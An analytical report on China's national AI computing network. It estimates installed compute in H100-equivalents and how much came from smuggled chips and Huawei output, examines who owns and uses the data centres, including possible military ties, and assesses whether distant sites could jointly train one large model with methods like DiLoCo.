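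In a companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* (2026), Nick Corvino estimated the same total from the demand side. He estimated that China's chatbots, business software, surveillance and other services use 237,000 H100-equivalents at any moment. He raised this to 431,000 to allow for idle time, added 128,000 for training, and divided the result by 20%, his guess at the share of all Chinese AI chips that are in use. This gave 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million.

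The two ChinaTalk estimates agree almost exactly, though Corvino concedes that this could be luck. His method also seems to account for idle chips twice, before the final division and again in it. Dividing the combined chips for running services and training directly by 20% would give about 1.8 million, so his estimate only weakly supports Zakaria's.

### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

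Smuggled chips account for much of the uncertainty, because nobody knows what share of the trade investigators have found. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the size of the trade in two ways, from exports and from sales in China. For exports, Epoch AI added up the chips named in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It scaled this up to about 530,000 by assuming that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the trade and adjusting for allegations that might prove false. For sales in China, it multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each one sells and got about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

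Combining the two gives an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI describes this as roughly a third of China's computing power. That would put the national total at about 2 million H100-equivalents, somewhat above the official figure for the same date.

These studies are not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Zakaria used that estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of the center's method, so an error in the center's work could affect all three estimates.

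Two cases also make up most of Epoch AI's 300,000. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia's auditors at first failed to find about 50,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said that it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the chips never went to China, Epoch AI's count of alleged cases would fall by more than a third. But Grunewald also cites a report in The Information of deals that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, though some of these may be the same chips.

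Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling that doesn't depend on catching smugglers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (2026).

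*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, identifies a larger discrepancy. China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers as well as AI servers. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is the price of an AI server.

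Nanos and colleagues, who also use private data, conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.2 million H100s, or fewer newer chips with more computing power. This figure is near the top of Epoch AI's range, but it covers most of 2026, when the trade seems to have grown.

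### What has China added in 2026?

Zakaria's count stops around the end of 2025, and much of the new supply since then has come from Huawei. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the same rated computing power as 880,000 H100s. The estimate is based on memory supply, because Huawei can't get enough of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips normally need.

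Other analysts expect much less. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. A B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the estimate equals about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Legal imports have added little. Grunewald estimates only about 40,000 Nvidia H200s, which are essentially H100s with more memory, have entered mainland China since the US government began allowing their sale in December 2025.

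Adding these H200s and half of Huawei's annual output to Zakaria's 1.8 million gives a mid-2026 total of about 2.3 million H100-equivalents using Epoch AI's figures, or about 2 million using the lower figures. Neither total includes chips smuggled in during 2026 or chips made by Huawei's Chinese rivals. The official June figure of 2.2 million falls between the two totals.

In October the Institute for Progress estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power, about 1 million of it rented abroad, according to the Russian trade outlet ServerNews (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That leaves about 3.6 million inside China, well above the official total of 2.5 million in July. Growth since July would explain only part of the difference. The rest might be chips that are in China but not yet running, or chips that their owners have not reported.

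The rented chips may soon matter more to the network. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed the loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that robust enforcement, combined with a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 licences, would widen the American lead in computing power over Chinese firms from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. Developers who lost access to chips overseas would have to do more of their training in China.

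### Which chips are they?

By Zakaria's figures, about half of the computing power inside China comes from Chinese-designed chips, with Huawei supplying nearly 40%. The rest comes mostly from Nvidia. The most common Nvidia model in his list is the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each has only 15% of an H100's speed, so together they equal 224,000 H100s. The H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth, so this comparison understates its usefulness for answering users' questions, but not for training.

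The reference run would need 13% of the national total, but that total mixes different kinds of chips, and a developer would much rather train on one family of powerful chips than on a mixture that needs different software. Zakaria counted about 116,000 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and smuggled chips equivalent to another 452,000 H100s. The reference run would need about half of that combined stock. If the developer used Huawei's 910C instead, it would need nearly 60% of the 910Cs in the count. In either case, the chips belong to many different owners.

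The leading developers still prefer Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all relied mainly on them. Universities have them too. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China, and found that university purchases were one of the routes.

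Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from early-stage projects. The government does not appear to have published the order, so its exact scope is uncertain. If officials enforce it, the machines Beijing can most easily direct will increasingly use Huawei chips, while the best Nvidia chips stay with private companies.

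### Why the paper total could mislead

Even an accurate total would overstate what the chips can do. EFLOPS measure peak speed, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further short of their peak than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature. If Chinese chips averaged 30% of peak speed instead of 40%, the reference run would need about 18% of the June total. An EFLOPS total also doesn't distinguish chips built for training from other chips. Half of Huawei's planned output for 2026 is the 950PR, a model with slower memory, designed for the early stage of answering a query.

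Some of the capacity may not exist yet. China Mobile's AI data centres have a "contracted scale" of more than 7 gigawatts, according to China Daily. Huawei's site at Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At that ratio, 7 gigawatts would supply 3.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the official total for the whole country. Most of China Mobile's figure must therefore be capacity that has not been built yet. Nothing suggests that MIIT has counted it as installed, but a local office might report a smaller planned project that way.

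Local officials have reasons to overstate their computing power, because a large EFLOPS figure helps them compete for investment and for a place in national plans. Exaggeration has happened in individual projects. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes Chinese media reports from around 2024 about "fake" and "pseudo" clusters that supposedly had 10,000 AI chips. Machines may also be counted more than once, because the same machine can belong to a telecom operator, appear on a city's platform and be resold by a broker. The identifiers that MIIT now assigns to machines should reduce this double counting if both official systems use them.

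Other errors make the total too low. Companies may be reluctant to report their machines, and owners of smuggled chips have an extra reason not to report them. Selling such chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI notes, but the owners could lose their supplier if the information leaked.

Some of the reported growth may also reflect better counting by officials. MIIT's figures imply 789 EFLOPS in June 2025, and the National Data Administration reported 1,590 at the end of that year. Taken at face value, these figures mean that China added the equivalent of about 810,000 H100s in six months. For the whole of 2025, Epoch AI estimates 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and 800,000 Huawei chips, which are equivalent to perhaps another 450,000 H100s. Most of that supply would have had to arrive and start running after June to account for the increase. It seems more likely that part of the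 jump came from machines officials had previously missed, or from a difference between the two agencies' definitions.

The close match between the official total and the independent ones makes a tenfold exaggeration very unlikely, but it can't rule out an error of 30% or 40%, because inflated local reports and unreported private chips might cancel out.

### What is the money for?

The firmest official spending figure is in MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communications sector, published in September 2026. Under the plan, cumulative investment in information infrastructure would reach 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) by the end of 2030, according to China Daily. That total presumably includes mobile networks and fibre as well as data centres, so it is an upper limit on the plan's spending on AI computing.

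A figure of 2 trillion yuan for the computing network from 2026 to 2030 has also circulated, but it does not seem to come from any published plan or budget. The sum could plausibly be part of the 3.8 trillion yuan, though that does not show that the government has committed the money.

Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Reaching 9,800 EFLOPS would require another 7.7 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $608 billion at that price. That is more than the 3.8 trillion yuan, and about twice the unconfirmed 2 trillion. The target may still be reachable, because computing power should get cheaper by 2030 and private companies may spend outside the plan.

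### What the statistics leave out

The national totals are not broken down by site, chip model or owner, but some clusters publish their own figures. Qingyang, in Gansu, had more than 50 EFLOPS of intelligent computing and 31,000 racks by mid-2025, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News. But a cluster can contain many buildings with different owners, so its total does not show how many accelerators could work together on one model.

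Chinese officials can collect much of the missing detail through platforms such as Xiamen's. Foreigners have to piece it together from outside, and their data is incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used a database of known AI clusters, found that China had 15% of the clusters' combined performance and the United States had 75%. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese part of such data as a lower bound, and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

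Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate a somewhat lower share, about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022. Customs records can include chips in data centres that nobody has noticed, but they don't show where in China a chip went.

Ownership is perhaps the hardest gap to fill. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, one of China's leading AI developers and the maker of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are right, even a complete list of server owners would have included the drone distributor but not Moonshot.

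## Who uses the machines, and how much capacity is idle?

State telecom carriers own about a third of China's data-centre capacity, and private technology companies are the biggest users of much of the rest. The documented work is mostly ordinary, such as storing hospital scans, running city services and answering chatbot users. Chinese companies have also trained large models on Chinese chips, but the best-documented run was about a hundredth the size of the reference run. No public evidence proves that a military training run has taken place. The data centres have plenty of empty space, but good chips were scarce in 2026.

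### Landlords, chip owners and tenants

One company may own a data-centre building, another may own the chips inside it, and a third may rent those chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus in Inner Mongolia where VNET is the landlord and the chips possibly belong to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. Epoch AI estimates that the campus holds Huawei chips equivalent to 123,000 H100s, about 50% more than Huawei's own site at Horinger. It projects that the campus will have the equivalent of 388,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2027, which would be enough to do the reference run there alone.

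The broadest outside survey, SemiAnalysis's *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), covers more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. It found that the state carriers own a third of national capacity, down from a majority in the 2010s, and that ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth and rents nearly all of it. The two shares may overlap, since ByteDance can rent from a carrier, and both include ordinary servers.

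The carriers seem to hold a much smaller share of the AI chips. China Mobile's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) gives its intelligent computing capacity as 112.7 EFLOPS at FP16, or about 114,000 H100-equivalents. That is 5% of the national total for June, and it includes capacity that China Mobile rents from others. Adding everything that China Telecom's scheduler reportedly connects would bring the two companies' share to about 11%. China Unicom would add more, but most of China's AI chips probably belong to companies that Beijing controls less directly than the carriers.

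The table gives examples of each kind of owner. Most come from Hanso's early-2025 list of investors. The local-government examples come from *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a study by Strider, an American company that sells intelligence services, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that promotes American competitiveness in AI.

| Owner or operator | Examples |
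|---|---|
| State carriers | China Mobile at Qingyang, Wuhu and Horinger; China Telecom at Zhangjiakou and Chongqing; China Unicom at Shaoguan |
| Huawei | Wuhu, Horinger and the Guizhou hub |
| Private internet and cloud companies | Alibaba at Zhangjiakou; Tencent in Guizhou and Ningxia; Baidu in Ningxia; ByteDance at Wuhu |
| Local-government companies | Two state-owned firms behind a centre in Chengdu; Hainan province's transport investment company |
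| Public laboratories | Pengcheng Laboratory in the Greater Bay Area; Zijinshan Laboratory at Qingyang |
| Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps | 37 data centres, outside the eight hubs |

Hanso also lists several state banks, mostly at Horinger and in Guizhou, and Amazon Web Services in Ningxia. The Corps is overseeing a data centre at Shuanghe in Xinjiang, near the border with Kazakhstan. The centre's planned capacity is 5 EFLOPS, which is less than 2% of what the reference run needs, even if the figure refers to FP16.

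Private companies have moved inland when the price was low enough. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in Inner Mongolia, according to Xinhua. But many machines are still close to the big cities. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* cites official research from 2025 that ranks Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu ahead of every western province for data-centre chips. Langfang, in Hebei, is an hour's drive from Beijing and has 36 data centres, whose customers include Huawei and the online retailer JD.com.

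### What work do they do?

Medical imaging is one of the better-documented uses. China Mobile's imaging cloud covers nearly 1,900 hospitals and more than 90 million insured people. China Telecom runs a platform that helps teachers mark work at over 2,000 schools, according to *Operator Best Practices AI Large Model Empowering Verticals Use Cases 2025* (2025), a collection of case studies from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body.

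City governments are customers too. Hanso reports that Qingyang uses a DeepSeek model in its public services, and that an AI system in Changsha monitors the hygiene of street vendors selling rice noodles. A computing centre at Lichuan, in the mountains of Hubei, serves tourism and government offices and processes data for a neighbouring satellite ground station.

Most of these examples come from state media or the companies themselves, which naturally choose appealing ones. They show that the machines do varied work, but not how many chips each kind of work uses. The evidence for film rendering is weaker still. A researcher at a government institute told Xinhua that the network can serve it, but didn't name a film rendered there.

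A DeepSeek model answering questions in Wuhu or Qingyang is no evidence that DeepSeek trained it there. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough chips can install a copy. Hanso writes that the network's computing power supports both training and running DeepSeek's models, and points to the Wuhu cluster. But the source is a notice from Wuhu's data bureau, and the title mentions only the model's launch there.

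### Has anyone trained a large model on them?

Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, announced in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tested whether this was plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only about 48 billion of them on each token. Meituan trained it on about 35 trillion tokens, and each active parameter needs roughly six operations per token:

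6 × 48 × 10^9 × 35 × 10^12 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 chips would need about 33 days for this, assuming they run at 30% of peak speed and lose some time to failures. He judges Meituan's account technically feasible and thinks the chips were similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B, an older model than the 910C. The run shows that Chinese chips can complete a substantial training job, though the reference run would be a hundred times larger. Cunningham doesn't say who owns the cluster or where it is, so LongCat is not evidence that anyone trained a large model on state or carrier machines.

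The carriers have the equipment to train models. China Mobile has several clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators each, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026), and has developed a 35-billion-parameter model called Jiutian. Even training a model of that size on as much text as Meituan used would take about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of the reference run.

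Shenzhen opened a cluster of similar size for public use in March 2026, with 10,000 Ascend 910Cs. Digital Today reports that about 50 institutions signed contracts for it. The cluster runs at about 11 EFLOPS, so the average customer would get the equivalent of roughly 200 H100s, enough to adapt an existing model or train a modest one.

An experiment at Ulanqab is a clearer case of training on a shared platform. In June 2026, Huawei and three Shenzhen institutions completed post-training of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model there, according to China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode*. They used a single 384-chip Huawei system, with about a thousandth of the peak speed that the reference run needs. Post-training adjusts a model after pre-training, the first stage, which takes far more computation. Adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters is still a demanding test of the hardware,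 but DeepSeek had already done the pre-training elsewhere.

It is less clear where DeepSeek trained its models. In a leaked transcript from July 2026, its founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly said the company had access to about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham calculates that these could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for pre-training. He also writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

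Some announcements make the available clusters sound larger than the evidence supports. Gizmochina's *Huawei Cloud reports 250% growth in AI computing power* (2025) describes 432 linked Huawei systems that form a 160,000-chip cluster and have run for more than two years without a major incident. Huawei had introduced that type of system only a few months earlier, so the cluster can't have run for that long. The 160,000 figure is more likely the maximum that the design allows. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that the computer maker Sugon presented a 100,000-chip system at a Shanghai trade fair, but that doesn't show that a customer has 100,000 of the chips running.

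### Does the Chinese military use the network?

Strider and SCSP make the most detailed public case that it does. Strider looked for sites that Chinese sources call intelligent computing or supercomputing centres and describe as doing machine learning or similar work. It kept those that had a Chinese owner and were announced before March 2025. Of the 207 centres it found, 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced.

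The study's total of more than 750 EFLOPS for these centres is mostly planned capacity. Strider classed a centre as operational if any part of it was working, then counted the full capacity planned for the site. It also added together figures at different numerical precisions.

Strider looked for military links among 856 organisations: 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers, plus the companies' direct parents. It found that 88, about 10%, had at least one tie to the armed forces, the defence industry or an organisation under American restrictions. Registering as a military supplier or selling to a restricted company counts as a tie. These criteria are loose for an industry that includes Huawei and the national carriers, which sell to almost everyone. Strider also found that 28 of the original 318 had done AI research with organisations in the United States, Japan or other allied countries,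 and that 18 of those 28 had also worked with institutes linked to the Chinese military.

A centre in Chengdu advertises "smart military" services, including drone development and the analysis of images for combat. It quite likely has military customers, though the advertisement doesn't prove that it does. Strider names Huawei as a co-founder of the centre but says it uses DCU accelerators, which are made by Huawei's competitor Hygon. Strider may have combined information about two facilities.

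One owner of an underwater data centre off Hainan is under American sanctions, and another is a registered military supplier. Strider reports only one workload there, a set of DeepSeek-based assistants. The site has 2 EFLOPS of capacity, less than 1% of what the reference run needs.

Strider also describes military AI products from two Chinese companies, Yuanting and Huaru. Yuanting's platform is built partly on an American language model, and Huaru has integrated DeepSeek into its own. Companies that build on existing models can make useful military software without a huge training run, so the armed forces could be a regular customer of the network without ever needing anything close to 293,000 H100-equivalents.

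The study's summary calls the armed forces a "central beneficiary" of the building programme. That claim goes further than the study's evidence, which is mainly contracts, ownership links, research partnerships and advertising. Strider sells this kind of analysis and provides its sources only on request, so outsiders can't easily check the individual ties. The study does not identify a military training run at any of the 207 centres.

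The Ulanqab experiment shows how little an institutional tie can prove. The Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology helped train a very large model on Huawei's chips. The university hosts defence laboratories and is under American sanctions, according to Strider and SCSP. But the experiment was apparently meant to show that the hardware worked, and anyone can download the model.

### Empty racks, unrented chips and idle chips

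Reports of idle data centres can refer to very different things. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, proposed three measures in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026):

- The **rack-up rate** is the share of available space that contains equipment. An empty rack has no chips in it, so it can't compute anything.
- The **allocation rate** is the share of installed chips that a customer has reserved. An unrented chip is ready to work but has no customer.
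- The **effective utilisation rate** is the share doing productive work. A rented chip can still be idle if its customer leaves it waiting.

The published rates do not all measure the same thing, and some don't say exactly what they measure.

| Period | Place | Measure | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 or after | A centre in an unnamed western city | Rack-up | Below 50% | Irene and Nick |
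| Late 2024 or after | The same centre | Use of installed servers | Below 30% | Irene and Nick |
| May 2025 | Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters | Rack use | 34–41% | Hanso |
| March 2026 | Shenzhen's 910C cluster | Bookings | 92% | Digital Today |
| June 2026 | China Mobile | Use of AI capacity in service | Over 90% | China Mobile |

At the unnamed western centre, servers filled less than half the racks and their use was below 30%, so under 15% of the planned capacity was working. The 34–41% figures for Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei cover racks, so they can't measure how busy the chips were. Many racks there hold storage or ordinary servers, a pattern Chinese analysts jokingly call "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

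Other accounts from that period are vaguer. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in The Strategist, puts use at some data centres in western China as low as 20% to 30%, against an official goal of more than 60%. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* repeats a report in MIT Technology Review, based on Chinese local publications, that up to 80% of new capacity was idle. The 80% figure was repeated from one publication to the next without a clear definition of "idle", so it is a poor basis for estimating how many chips were free.

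The overbuilding was real. Sixth Tone describes more than 500 new projects announced at the height of the boom, from late 2023 to early 2024, some of which are now idle. Local officials wanted investment, and developers built before they had customers. Everlyn and colleagues add that the industry grew up serving many small customers, which left it with both vacant buildings and a shortage of space suited to AI.

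By 2026 the shortage of good chips had become the more pressing problem. In April, Chan told a US congressional committee that limited access to computing power was holding back Chinese AI developers, especially start-ups (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). In July, Liang reported that advanced capacity was running short, while incompatible software and poor scheduling left some weaker capacity underused (Liang 2026, *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*).

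Prices rose too. The monthly rent for an H100 server around Beijing went from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, according to CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). CFi.CN is an investor news feed, and it doesn't name its source for these figures. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that a rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips had reached $2.8 million on the black market by November. Few buyers would pay that much if suitable chips were idle in Gansu.

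China Mobile's figure of over 90% is consistent with this, but it covers only resources already in service, and it is unclear whether "utilization" means chips that are reserved or chips that are running. Shenzhen's 92% is a booking rate. Neither figure would show if a customer reserved 1,000 chips but used only half of them.

### Could the spare capacity serve one large run?

No reliable national utilisation rate for AI chips seems to exist, so any estimate of idle capacity depends on an assumption. If 10% of the June total was free, that would be about 220,000 H100-equivalents, too few to finish the reference run in 100 days. If 30% was free, that would be about 660,000, more than twice the number needed. Corvino's guess that only a fifth of China's AI chips are in use would leave almost 1.8 million free, but that guess is hard to reconcile with the shortages of 2026.

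Most of the spare chips are also less powerful and have different software and owners, which means far fewer could work together on one run. If China Mobile's 90% figure means reserved chips, its spare capacity would be no more than about 11,000 H100-equivalents. With that capacity, the reference run would take seven years.

Zheng says that Chinese computing capacity is tight at peak times and idle off-peak. A developer can save a training run and resume it later, but chips available for eight hours a night do a third of the work of chips available all day. On that schedule, the reference run would need about 880,000 H100-equivalents, plus more to make up for the time lost in stopping and restarting.

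Empty racks could help a developer who already had chips to put in them. At the Ulanqab campus's ratio of power to computing, the reference run would need about 530 megawatts of IT power, roughly 2% of the capacity that Everlyn and colleagues tracked. But AI systems draw far more power per rack than ordinary servers, so many older buildings would first need new electrical and cooling equipment. Everlyn and colleagues also found that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, so an empty building saves some time but isn't essential.

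The weaker chips may be more useful for work other than the final training run. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model, and that experiments, tests and post-training account for the rest. Developers can do much of that other work on smaller or less capable clusters, which frees their best chips for the final run. To assemble enough of those best chips in 2026, a developer would probably still have had to take many from customers already using them.

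## Can one model be trained across distant data centres in the network?

Two or three large sites could probably train one model together today if they had the same kind of chip, one operator and very fast links. China Telecom has run models with more than 100 billion parameters across separate sites and lost only a few per cent in speed, but it used about a thousand chips, far fewer than the reference run needs. Newer training methods cut the traffic between sites enough that longer distances look feasible, though the public tests used small models. There is no public evidence that dozens of Chinese data centres can work together on one large model.

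### Why training usually stays in one place

In conventional training, all the machines update a shared model after each batch of data. They exchange updates so often that developers prefer to put them in one building, as Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, explains. A large model also doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers have to divide the work. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes three main ways of doing this:

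- **Tensor parallelism** splits the calculations inside each layer of the model among several chips, which must exchange results constantly.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. The groups pass intermediate results along, as on an assembly line.
- **Data parallelism** gives each group a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. After every step, the groups average the changes they have calculated.

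Tensor parallelism can't cross long distances. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Purple Mountain Laboratories, 2025) says it needs responses within microseconds. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 2,000 km of fibre, so engineers keep tensor parallelism inside a single server or a small group of servers. The other two methods tolerate delay much better, but they move a lot of data.

For data parallelism, the amount is easy to work out. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has an update of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it one way takes:

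| Link speed | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours |
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds |
| 400 Gbit/s | 40 seconds |
| 3.2 Tbit/s | 5 seconds |

Whether 40 seconds is too long depends on how long the chips calculate between exchanges. If the reference run trains a model that uses all trillion parameters on every token, and each step covers 60 million tokens, then at six operations per parameter per token a step takes 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The run's 293,000 H100-equivalents would finish that in about 3 seconds, so with a 400 Gbit/s link the chips would spend most of their time waiting. To keep up, the link would have to carry about 5 Tbit/s in each direction. Larger batches would leave more time between exchanges, but beyond some size the extra text in each batch improves the model very little.

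Developers already spread training over several buildings when they have to. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a design for a cluster too big for one building. The design keeps each copy of the model inside one building, or one zone of a building, and puts different copies in different buildings, so only the more delay-tolerant traffic crosses between buildings. But those buildings are close together, and a single high-performance network joins them.

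### How low-communication training works

The best-known way to make do with slower links is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind developed. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) sets out the basic procedure:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, H.
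3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the starting model. It also carries forward part of the previous rounds' changes, which gives a much better model than plain averaging.
6. Every site takes the new shared model and begins again.

With M sites, a starting model θ and site m's trained copy θ_m, the average in step 4 is:

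Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

Because the sites exchange data only once every H steps, total traffic falls by a factor of H. But in this basic form, the whole 2 terabytes still has to move at once while the chips wait. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into pieces and sends them at different times while training continues.

Google's 2026 experiments split the model into 24 pieces and exchanged each one every 24 steps, so one piece moved at every step. The trillion-parameter example would then send 83 gigabytes every 3 seconds, which needs about 214 Gbit/s in each direction instead of 5 Tbit/s. Exchanging each piece every 100 steps would need about 51 Gbit/s. The real saving may be larger. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation with eight data centres in which the required bandwidth fell from 198 Gbit/s to 0.84 Gbit/s.

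The newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets each site keep training without waiting for the others, even if one stalls. A central program running on ordinary processors collects pieces of the model from whichever sites are ready. It merges them, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends the result back.

The method requires every site to hold a full copy of the model and the optimiser's records, which together typically take about 16 bytes per parameter. A trillion-parameter model would therefore need 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s, not counting intermediate results. A site with 80,000 chips could easily hold this, but a site with 16 could not. It would have to train a smaller model on more text, which takes more computation to reach the same performance.

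Parshall estimated the extra computation with a simulator and found it trivial unless a run combined many sites, little memory and slow links. But nobody has published a measurement of it at the scale of the largest models.

The effect on model quality is also uncertain. The strongest favourable evidence comes from Google, where a model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens by eight separate groups of chips, averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for conventional training. On image tests it scored 58.8, against 58.7. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also found comparable results for models with up to 9 billion parameters, and reports that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow.

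*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) had a less encouraging result. Its system trained one small model across three supercomputers with different hardware and queues. Communication took only 6% of the time when the sites exchanged updates every 1,000 steps, so the system used the machines efficiently. But the model was clearly worse than a version trained in one place, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error where lower is better) of 34.7 against 28.2. The paper concludes that the value of such training today is "operational rather than competitive".

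These results may not conflict, since the gap could shrink with larger models and more frequent exchanges. But Google's 5-billion-parameter run took only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the reference run is 33,000 times larger. A developer that used low-communication training for a run that large would be taking a considerable risk with expensive chips, unless it had private results at larger scales.

### What have the public tests shown?

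China Telecom has taken the more conservative approach of keeping conventional training and building faster links between data centres. One trial used 120 km of installed fibre, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* describes another trial over 500 km.

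| Test | Model size | Chips | Distance | Link | Speed relative to one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, 120 km | 175 billion | 1,024 | 120 km of fibre | 800 Gbit/s per wavelength | Over 95% |
| China Telecom, 500 km | 177 billion | 1,024 | 500 km of looped fibre | 3.2 Tbit/s | 97–99% |
| Purple Mountain Laboratories | 101 billion | 24 | Over 2,000 km of fibre | Not stated | 89–98% |
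| Google DeepMind | 12 billion | Not stated | Four US regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | Not stated |

Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), from China Telecom and Huawei, describe what is probably the same 120 km trial in *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*. They measured a loss of 3% with 1,024 chips in two data centres.

In the later trial, China Telecom sent the signal through 500 km of fibre by looping it between data centres at Wuqing in Tianjin and Yinghai in Beijing, which are much less than 500 km apart. The trial was a fair test of delay and signal loss, but it gives little evidence of how hard it would be to get the same capacity between distant provinces. The link carried 3.2 Tbit/s for 1,024 chips, about a thirty-second of the bandwidth on the computing side.

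These percentages measure speed. Splitting the run shouldn't have made China Telecom's model worse, because the company used conventional pipeline and data parallelism. Google accepted some risk to quality so that it could use much slower links. Douillard reports that Google's 12-billion-parameter run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation over the same connections. But conventional synchronisation is poorly suited to those connections, and the figure doesn't show how the run's speed compares with training in one data centre.

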